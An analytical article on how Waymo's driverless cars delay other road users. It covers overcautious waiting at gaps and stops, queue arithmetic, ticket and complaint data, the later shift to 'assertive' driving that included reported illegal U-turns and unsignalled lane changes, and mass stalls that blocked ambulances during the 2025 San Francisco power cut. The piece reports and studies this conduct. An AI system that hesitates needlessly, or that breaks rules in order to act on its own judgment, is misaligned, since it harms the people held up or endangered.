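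Stopping isn't always safer. In December 2025, a Waymo turning right in Palo Alto, California, stopped in the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist. The cyclist entered against a red light, hit the side of the car and went to hospital with minor injuries. Understanding AI suggests the collision might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving.

### Where drivers notice it

At four-way stops, drivers have to agree on who goes first. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that a Waymo arriving at the same moment as another car used to let the other car go first. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, which makes it harder for software to judge whether they are giving way. According to Digital Trends, residents complained during Waymo's testing in Arizona that the cars made full three-second stops, braked abruptly, and had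 trouble turning left across fast traffic and merging onto busy highways.

An unprotected left turn is one across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The driver needs a gap of a certain length, and a slightly more cautious driver can wait much longer for one. If oncoming vehicles arrive at random at a rate of *q* per second and the driver needs a gap of *t* seconds, a standard formula gives:

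average wait = (e^(*qt*) − 1) ÷ *q* − *t*

| Gap the driver needs | Average wait with 600 oncoming vehicles an hour | Average wait with 1,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 4 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 9 seconds | 32 seconds |

Traffic engineers commonly assume that human drivers need a gap of about 4.5 seconds in oncoming traffic to turn left. In light traffic, a car that waits for a six-second gap barely delays the drivers behind it. In heavy traffic, it more than doubles their wait, and some of them will miss the green light. A car that waits for a longer gap to merge causes similar delays, and on a short ramp it may run out of road.

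On narrow streets, a car that keeps a wide margin will stop for an oncoming vehicle where a local driver would edge past. Stopping delays other traffic and also carries some risk. Two of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed were sideswipes of stopped Waymos on narrow streets.

Waymo's software must decide whether a stopped vehicle ahead is double-parked or just queuing, and then whether to cross the centre line to get past. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent Waymo passenger in San Francisco, told Bindley that her car once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. Anyone behind her Waymo had to get around two stopped vehicles instead of one.

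Keeping to the speed limit causes a steadier delay. Road to Autonomy's *Field Report*, an account of several days riding in Waymos in Silicon Valley, mentions that the cars kept strictly to the limit and changed lanes little. On a single-lane road where traffic would otherwise move at 30 mph, a car that keeps to a 25 mph limit delays the driver behind it by 24 seconds a mile. In a city, much of that delay may disappear at the next red light, where the faster driver would have had to wait anyway.

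Passenger stops are probably the most familiar complaint, because a taxi that can't find space at the kerb often stops in the lane. Six of the 78 crashes happened while a Waymo was picking up or dropping off a passenger, and in at least one of the 78 the car had stopped in a no-stopping zone. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Understanding AI that one can ask whether such a stop is lawful, or ask "would a taxi stop here?" The second question is fairer for judging extra delay, since human taxi drivers also stop where they shouldn't.

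### What a one-minute stop costs

Suppose a Waymo blocks a lane for 60 seconds on a street where 600 vehicles an hour arrive and nobody can get around it. Ten vehicles will be waiting when it moves off. Vehicles then leave the queue at 1,800 an hour, or 30 a minute, while another ten a minute join the back. The queue shrinks by 20 a minute and is gone after 30 seconds.

In those 90 seconds, 15 vehicles arrived. The first lost almost 60 seconds and the last almost none, so they lost an average of 30 seconds each, or 7.5 minutes in total.

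A human taxi that makes the same stop causes exactly the same delay. A difference arises only if the Waymo stops more often, chooses worse places or takes longer to leave. Time matters most, because a longer stop delays more vehicles and also delays each of them for longer:

total delay = ½ × arrival rate × (blocked time)² × clearing rate ÷ (clearing rate − arrival rate)

| Lane blocked for | Vehicles delayed | Average delay | Total delay |
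|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 | 10 seconds | 0.8 minutes |
| 40 seconds | 10 | 20 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 15 | 30 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| 120 seconds | 30 | 60 seconds | 30 minutes |

A Waymo that stops for one minute would cause more than twice the total delay of a taxi whose driver hurries the passenger and leaves after 40 seconds. In heavier traffic of 1,200 vehicles an hour, the same one-minute stop would delay 60 vehicles by a total of 30 minutes, four times as much as in the earlier example. On a street with a second lane, most drivers would go around the stopped car.

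### Complaints and partial records

Most of the published complaints are anecdotes. Residents of a cul-de-sac in northwest Atlanta told CBS News that Waymos repeatedly piled up there and blocked traffic (BGR, *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*). Mayor Daniel Lurie of San Francisco contacted the state about Waymos making a traffic jam worse on 4 July 2026 (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In June 2026, CNN reviewed complaints and city records from several places, including San Francisco, where residents described close calls with pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. CNN also highlighted a lawsuit by a cyclist who alleges brain and spinal injuries from colliding with Waymos that were blocking a bike lane (SFist, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, 2026).

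These accounts show that the problem is real, but not how common it is. Drivers seldom report losing 20 seconds behind a Waymo, while a strange or frightening incident may reach the national news.

California's official data exclude most everyday hesitation by design. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires companies to report a "stoppage event" only if the car has stopped, can't proceed without outside help and stays stopped for a set time, which is 30 seconds for fleet totals and two minutes for individual reports. Stopping at a light, yielding and picking up or dropping off passengers don't count. A Waymo that hesitates behind a delivery van for 90 seconds and then goes around it without help is therefore not counted.

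During the consultation, San Francisco asked for reports of every call for remote assistance, while Waymo and two competitors wanted to report only cars that staff had to retrieve in person. The commission chose a definition between the two. Even so, Waymo claims that the fleet-wide stoppage data in its quarterly reports is confidential.

The commission does require companies to report complaints, including those about "lane blocking". Waymo's California service had 13.0 complaints per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, two fewer than in the quarter before, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. But the total also covers matters such as accessibility and customer service, so it is a poor measure of how the cars affect the people stuck behind them.

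San Francisco's Traffic Management Center has called Waymo about driverless car incidents, mostly stalled cars, and those calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*. The average measures how long city staff spent on the phone, not how long buses or drivers had to wait.

Parking tickets are the best count of the cars' illegal stops. *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) reports a steep rise in tickets, based on city data. *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (Electrek, 2026) lists obstructing traffic, double parking and stopping in bike lanes among the violations. The fleet also grew, so the table compares the tickets with Waymo's mileage in the area, estimated from its data releases and the IIHS study.

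| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Million driverless miles in the area | Tickets per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 13.5 | 44 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | about 37.5 | about 111 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | about 32 | about 129 |

Tickets per mile have almost tripled since 2024, so growth in driving explains only part of the increase. The rate may have risen even more within the city, because Waymo has added service elsewhere in the Bay Area. The cars may be stopping illegally more often, or parking officers may be ticketing them more readily. Many of the ticketed violations probably had no effect on traffic, since a car can break a parking rule without blocking a lane. Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from the cars' mistakes.

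### What traffic studies measure

No published study appears to measure how much Waymo's current driverless fleet delays other traffic. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) questions whether driverless cars will reduce congestion, as their supporters have long expected.

Hu and colleagues (2023) used recordings that Waymo released for research to examine automated vehicles' effect on traffic. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), which cites their paper, tests the recordings against independently collected vehicle movements. The recordings are mostly short clips, which can show how closely one car follows another but are too short to show how a queue builds up behind a hesitant car and clears again.

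*Ego2Flow* (2026) is a benchmark that tests driving software by simulating whole journeys on maps drawn from real roads. It measures throughput (the number of trips completed per hour) and mean delay (the average time lost compared with travel at free-flow speed). A vehicle that moves at half that speed for a minute loses 30 seconds. Speeding doesn't make up for earlier delay, and time spent moving illegally counts as no progress, so a system can't improve its own score by breaking rules. The results still depend on how realistically the simulated human drivers behave.

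A second simulation, in *Integrated Balanced and Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), covers routes and departure times rather than hesitation. A robotaxi operator that considered only its own fleet kept that fleet's delay very low, while delay for other traffic stayed relatively high. Other drivers still benefited somewhat from the smoother flow. The result suggests that a company acting in its own interest will remove some congestion but may have little reason to remove the part that delays everyone else.

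### The move to assertive driving

In December 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because passive cars become disruptive. Waymo made the change through regular software updates, so it has no single starting date.

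Ludwick's main example was a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. The rules forbid both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Jeffries used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown, but now finds that they handle the area as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass very close to other cars.

Other people described the new behaviour as rude or illegal:

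- In September 2025, Sophia Yen, a startup founder, was behind two Waymos that changed lanes at the same time in a San Francisco tunnel. Yen compared the driving to that of "an aggressive, New York taxi driver".
- The same month, police in San Bruno, south of the city, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. California police could not then cite a car without a driver, though a change in the law was on its way.
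- Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of it in a crosswalk.
- In Pacific Heights, a Waymo at a four-way stop moved off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and then changed lanes without signalling.

One resident had also heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully, and Ludwick would not comment on particular incidents. Futurism argued that driving more like people weakens the safety argument for the cars. That would be a serious objection if the software now allowed riskier driving, but these anecdotes don't show that it does.

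Developers can make a hesitant car go sooner in two ways. They can raise the risk they tolerate, which saves time but causes more collisions, or they can improve the car's predictions so that it recognises more of the safe gaps. In the earlier example, if better prediction cut the chance that the other driver won't give way from 1% to 0.01%, *p* would fall to 1 in a million and the car could go without a higher risk limit. Outsiders can't tell how much of each Waymo did.

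Going around a delivery truck doesn't clearly belong to either group, because it involves deciding which traffic rule matters more. That kind of decision can go wrong. The school-bus recall, for example, concerned a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of other vehicles' way.

### Did crash rates rise afterwards?

If Waymo had simply accepted more risk, its crash rate should have gone up. The releases through December 2025 and June 2026 allow a rough comparison:

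| | Through December 2025 | Added by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Million miles | 170.7 | 100.6 |
| Any-injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Reduction against the human benchmark | 82% | 83% |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Reduction against the human benchmark | 83% | 80% |

The any-injury rate fell by 15% and the airbag rate rose by 13%, but both changes could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 38% fall to a 15% rise for the any-injury rate, and from a 28% fall to a 77% rise for the airbag rate. A large increase in injuries is therefore unlikely, but a modest increase in harder collisions could have gone unnoticed.

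The comparison is imperfect because the first column includes autumn 2025, when people were already complaining about assertive driving. But Waymo's cumulative reduction in any-injury crashes relative to human drivers was 80% in mid-2025 and is now 82%. Unless revisions to the data explain the change, the reduction was at least as large over the miles added since then as over the earlier miles.

Collisions reported in California, which include even the slightest contact, rose at about the time of the complaints, from 6.2 per 100,000 trips in the third quarter of 2025 to 7.1 in the fourth, according to Robotaxi Tracker. That increase could be due to chance, and collisions per ride fell in the summer of 2026. On balance, the evidence suggests that Waymo made its cars more assertive without noticeably increasing injuries, but it can't show whether the cars now frighten more pedestrians.

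### How much delay is an injury worth?

Some of the delay comes from obeying the law. Cossette Drossler, who lives in Pacific Heights, told Bindley she doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around. She makes rolling stops herself, but doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when that is safe. A full stop helps protect pedestrians the driver hasn't seen, though her impatience is understandable. Keeping to the speed limit can also hold up other drivers, but it would be odd to fault Waymo for that, since a car at 30 mph carries 44% more kinetic energy than one at 25 mph.

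Waiting when a gap in traffic is already safe to enter is harder to defend, because it delays people without preventing a crash. Wilkins reports that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said robotaxis impose burdens on other road users "that are not there with human drivers". Koopman acknowledges that the benefits may outweigh these burdens.

Whether the delays outweigh the safety benefit depends partly on how much time other drivers lose for each injury crash avoided, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Waymo estimates that it has avoided 841 injury crashes, or about one every 320,000 miles. At about eight miles per trip, including empty driving, that is one for roughly every 40,000 trips. Suppose one trip in ten blocks a lane for a minute, as in the queue example, and a human-driven taxi would have caused no delay. For each injury crash avoided,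 about 60,000 drivers would then lose an average of 30 seconds, or 500 hours in all.

Most people would probably accept half a minute's wait to spare someone an injury, though 500 hours in total is not trivial, and delaying a full bus would add far more to the total than delaying one car. The true total could be much lower or higher, because nobody has published how often Waymos cause delays that a human driver would have avoided. Crashes also delay traffic. By the same formula, a crash that closes a lane for half an hour would delay other drivers by about 110 hours in total, so preventing it would offset about a fifth of the 500 hours.

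## Cars that stop and block the road

A Waymo that pauses at a junction usually moves off within seconds. If its software can't resolve the situation, the car stays put until a remote agent supplies the information it needs or somebody comes to drive it away. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, one of which delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

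### How a stop turns into a blockage

Suppose a Waymo stops at a junction half closed by roadworks and sends a question to remote assistance. An agent looks at the scene and gives advice, usually promptly, Waymo says. The software can still reject that advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

If the advice doesn't help, the car usually has to wait for a roadside crew. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that remote staff could move a stopped car in rare circumstances but had never done so in service on US roads. In early December 2025, two empty Waymos touched while turning on a dead-end street in San Francisco and blocked a third. A crew drove them back to the depot, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

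Any of these stages can take too long. The agents may all be busy, or their answer may not solve the problem. The crew may be far away, and it has to get through the traffic that the stopped car is holding up.

Firefighters who find a Waymo in their way first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to a company agent through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the agent can't get the car to move either, the company can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Every attempt takes a firefighter away from the emergency. This sequence comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

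In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That can be enough if the cars seldom need help, but a queue forms when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. For example, if agents could answer 20 requests a minute and 24 arrived, the backlog would grow by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take six minutes to reach an agent.

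### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut followed a fire at a PG&E substation. It affected about a third of the city and some 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and it did not move until it had an answer.

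The timeline combines the city's records with the account that Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 pm | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
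| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to clear a car that is blocking the way to a fire |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of blockages than at any other time that day |

Reports peaked after the suspension of rides, probably because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a parking space or a depot.

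Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service and had not yet adapted them to its current scale. The checks had worked in smaller outages, when fewer cars needed an answer at once.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the cars made all 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the suspension, they averaged about 20 a minute. Seventy agents who took 30 seconds per request could handle 140 a minute. So the requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer to answer, or reached only some of the agents. Lost connections may also have contributed, since the outage knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long agents took to answer them.

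### How many cars stalled, and for how long

Waymo at first claimed its stoppage figures were confidential, but disclosed them at the end of January. 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They stopped 1,593 times, an average of nearly two stops per car, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

People had to move stalled Waymos manually at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stops, but mistakenly describes them as that many stalled robotaxis. There were only 829 Waymos in the area.

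Waymo points out that the total includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. But even if only half the stops happened at dark signals, that would be one long stop for about every nine signals crossed. The cars could therefore handle most dark signals, as Waymo says, and still block many junctions.

Nobody outside Waymo and the CPUC knows how long the worst stops lasted. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised to San Francisco's supervisors (the city's elected legislators) for the disruption but declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

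The effect on overall traffic is also uncertain. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and the dark signals, and SFMTA agrees that it is hard to separate the cars' contribution from other causes. City records list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The records list more than one car in a quarter of the 42 incidents. Waymo recorded 1,593 stops, so most of them evidently do not appear in the city's records.

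### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals surge. In December, it took almost an hour after the surge to suspend rides, so an earlier warning could have kept many cars from getting stuck. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars cross dark signals there with fewer requests for confirmation. It told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to prioritise the most urgent problems.

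With fewer confirmation checks, Waymo's cars should block fewer junctions, but they also make more decisions on their own at junctions where other drivers are improvising. Waymo has not published results showing how well its cars now handle a large outage.

Some cars kept stopping in the following days, while parts of the city were still without power. No later power cut appears to have caused a stall on the same scale. But on 4 July 2026, a roadside crew had to clear Waymos from congested streets in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF reported that Waymo attributed the congestion partly to unplanned road closures. The blackout changes deal only with dark traffic signals, so they would not have helped with the closures.

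### Delays to fire engines, ambulances and buses

San Francisco's fire department identified three emergency responses that Waymos disrupted on 20 December. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. At a fire near Grant Avenue, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another unit on its way there. A dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline at 5:43 pm was still on hold ten minutes later.

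In the third case, the ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Staff had asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 pm and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a crew would arrive.

City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Emergency calls from the public were 43% above average at the time. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, according to Futurism's *Beta Tested*.

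The exceptional power cut was not the only reason Waymo's hotline was slow in December. The company had already had a warning on 8 June 2025, when, during another emergency in the city, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

The records also include seven cases in which a stationary Waymo blocked a vehicle run by Muni, the city's public transport service. One delay lasted 41 minutes. With 40 passengers aboard, they would have lost about 27 hours in total. SFMTA says the true number of blockages was higher because its staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of only two.

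Outside San Francisco, the evidence is thinner:

- In August 2025, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire close to Redwood City, California. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The senator's statement doesn't name the company.
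- A bystander's video shows a Waymo blocking an ambulance and other emergency vehicles after a gunman had killed three people outside a bar in Austin, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. AI Directory gives a delay of about two minutes for an ambulance in Austin, probably in the same incident, but its account is second-hand.

None of these accounts says that a delay harmed a patient. The city's filing on the 40-minute delay doesn't include the patient's condition, the outcome, or whether another ambulance got there first. A delay that long could be dangerous, but there is no public evidence that this one was. The reports from Austin don't connect any of the deaths with the Waymo either.

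Driverless cars were already stopping unexpectedly in San Francisco before the power cut. By August 2023, the city knew of almost 600 such stops, and its fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). These figures combine Waymo and Cruise, so they can't serve as a baseline for Waymo alone.

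The problem appears to have worsened again in 2026. According to AI Directory, San Francisco officials spoke of "backsliding", and the fire chief complained that Waymos now often block fire station exits. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that in July NHTSA identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies. Without counts per mile, we cannot tell how much of the increase comes from having more cars on the road.

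### Why crash rates miss these events

If a Waymo holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, the delay is not counted as a crash. Any harm from the delay would be to a patient several streets away, and crash databases would not link it to the car.

Averages also hide how these stops cluster. Suppose 800 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in any given hour. On average, 0.8 of them break down per hour, and the chance of ten or more breaking down in the same hour is about 1 in 70 million. Now suppose a shared problem stops a fleet of 800 robotaxis for one hour in every 1,000. The average is still 0.8 per hour, but all 800 cars stop together about once every six weeks.

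Cars that stop together also take longer to clear. If Waymo had ten roadside crews and each needed half an hour per car, clearing one stalled car would take half an hour and clearing 63 would take three and a half hours.

A problem can affect many cars at once without being a software fault like those behind Waymo's recalls. In December, the cars were waiting for confirmation, as Waymo had designed them to, but they all depended on the same remote agents. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed from pictures of the scene that some robotaxis also blocked each other. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each one separately. Human drivers were caught in the same gridlock, but they didn't have to wait for a remote agent's permission to move.

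An earthquake would be a harder test, since it could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that thousands of robotaxis would then block the road. That number is too high for San Francisco at present, judging by the 829 cars in December, but it may not be if the fleet grows as planned. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported Koopman's argument that after a failure like this one, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. San Francisco has similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

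### Who can clear the road

California has added several rules since the power cut, many of them under a 2024 law, AB 1777. Most are now in force.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Police can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law | In force, with no set penalty |
| Cars must leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official emergency instruction | In force since 1 July 2026 |
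| Companies must answer their emergency hotline within 30 seconds | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can limit a company's fleet size, area or hours | In the regulations of April 2026 |
| Companies must send a technician when emergency officials ask for one | Signed into law, but not in force until July 2028 |

The notices have limited force. A company must report a notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on companies to report their own violations. A human driver who gets enough tickets loses their licence, but the DMV has not yet established what repeated notices will mean for a company, according to Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. The California State Assembly says the notices start on 1 January 2026, while the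 DMV announced 1 July.

The two-minute rule addresses what happened near Grant Avenue, where the city twice told driverless car companies to avoid the area before it asked Waymo to remove the car. But an instruction to leave does little if the car is already stuck and waiting for an agent. The hotline rule could help more. If Waymo had answered all 31 calls within 30 seconds, the dispatchers would have waited no more than 16 minutes in total.

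Companies must now also report "immobilisations" to the DMV, including how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. This is an improvement, but the definition covers only cars that stop in an active traffic lane and that somebody then has to retrieve or drive. In December, no more than about 63 of the 1,593 stops would have qualified.

In January, the CPUC, which licenses the passenger service, questioned Waymo about the San Francisco power cut, and in May it asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions. On 14 August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of northern and southern California. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the power cut. Staff replied in the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that road safety was a matter for the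 DMV and that local control was a policy question for a separate proceeding. The approval therefore shows that Waymo's passenger safety plan met the requirements, but not that the commission expects the cars to cope with another blackout.

Cities can ticket illegally parked cars, but they can't decide whether or where robotaxis operate. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor proposed fining companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The city also wants access to Waymo's confidential data on the number, length and location of stops.

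The strongest measure is SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Until it takes effect, companies don't have to send anyone to the scene when their cars block the road, according to Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. The new law requires them to do so, to tell cities when an outage affects their cars, and to report their response times to the state every quarter. A company faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each car still blocking an ambulance, fire engine or police vehicle 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The maximum fine for other violations is $5,000, and cities can take companies to court.

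The 30 minutes start when a technician is requested, not when the car first blocks the way. In the ambulance case, staff first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 pm, so the higher fine would have applied only if the car had still been in the way after 5:58 pm.
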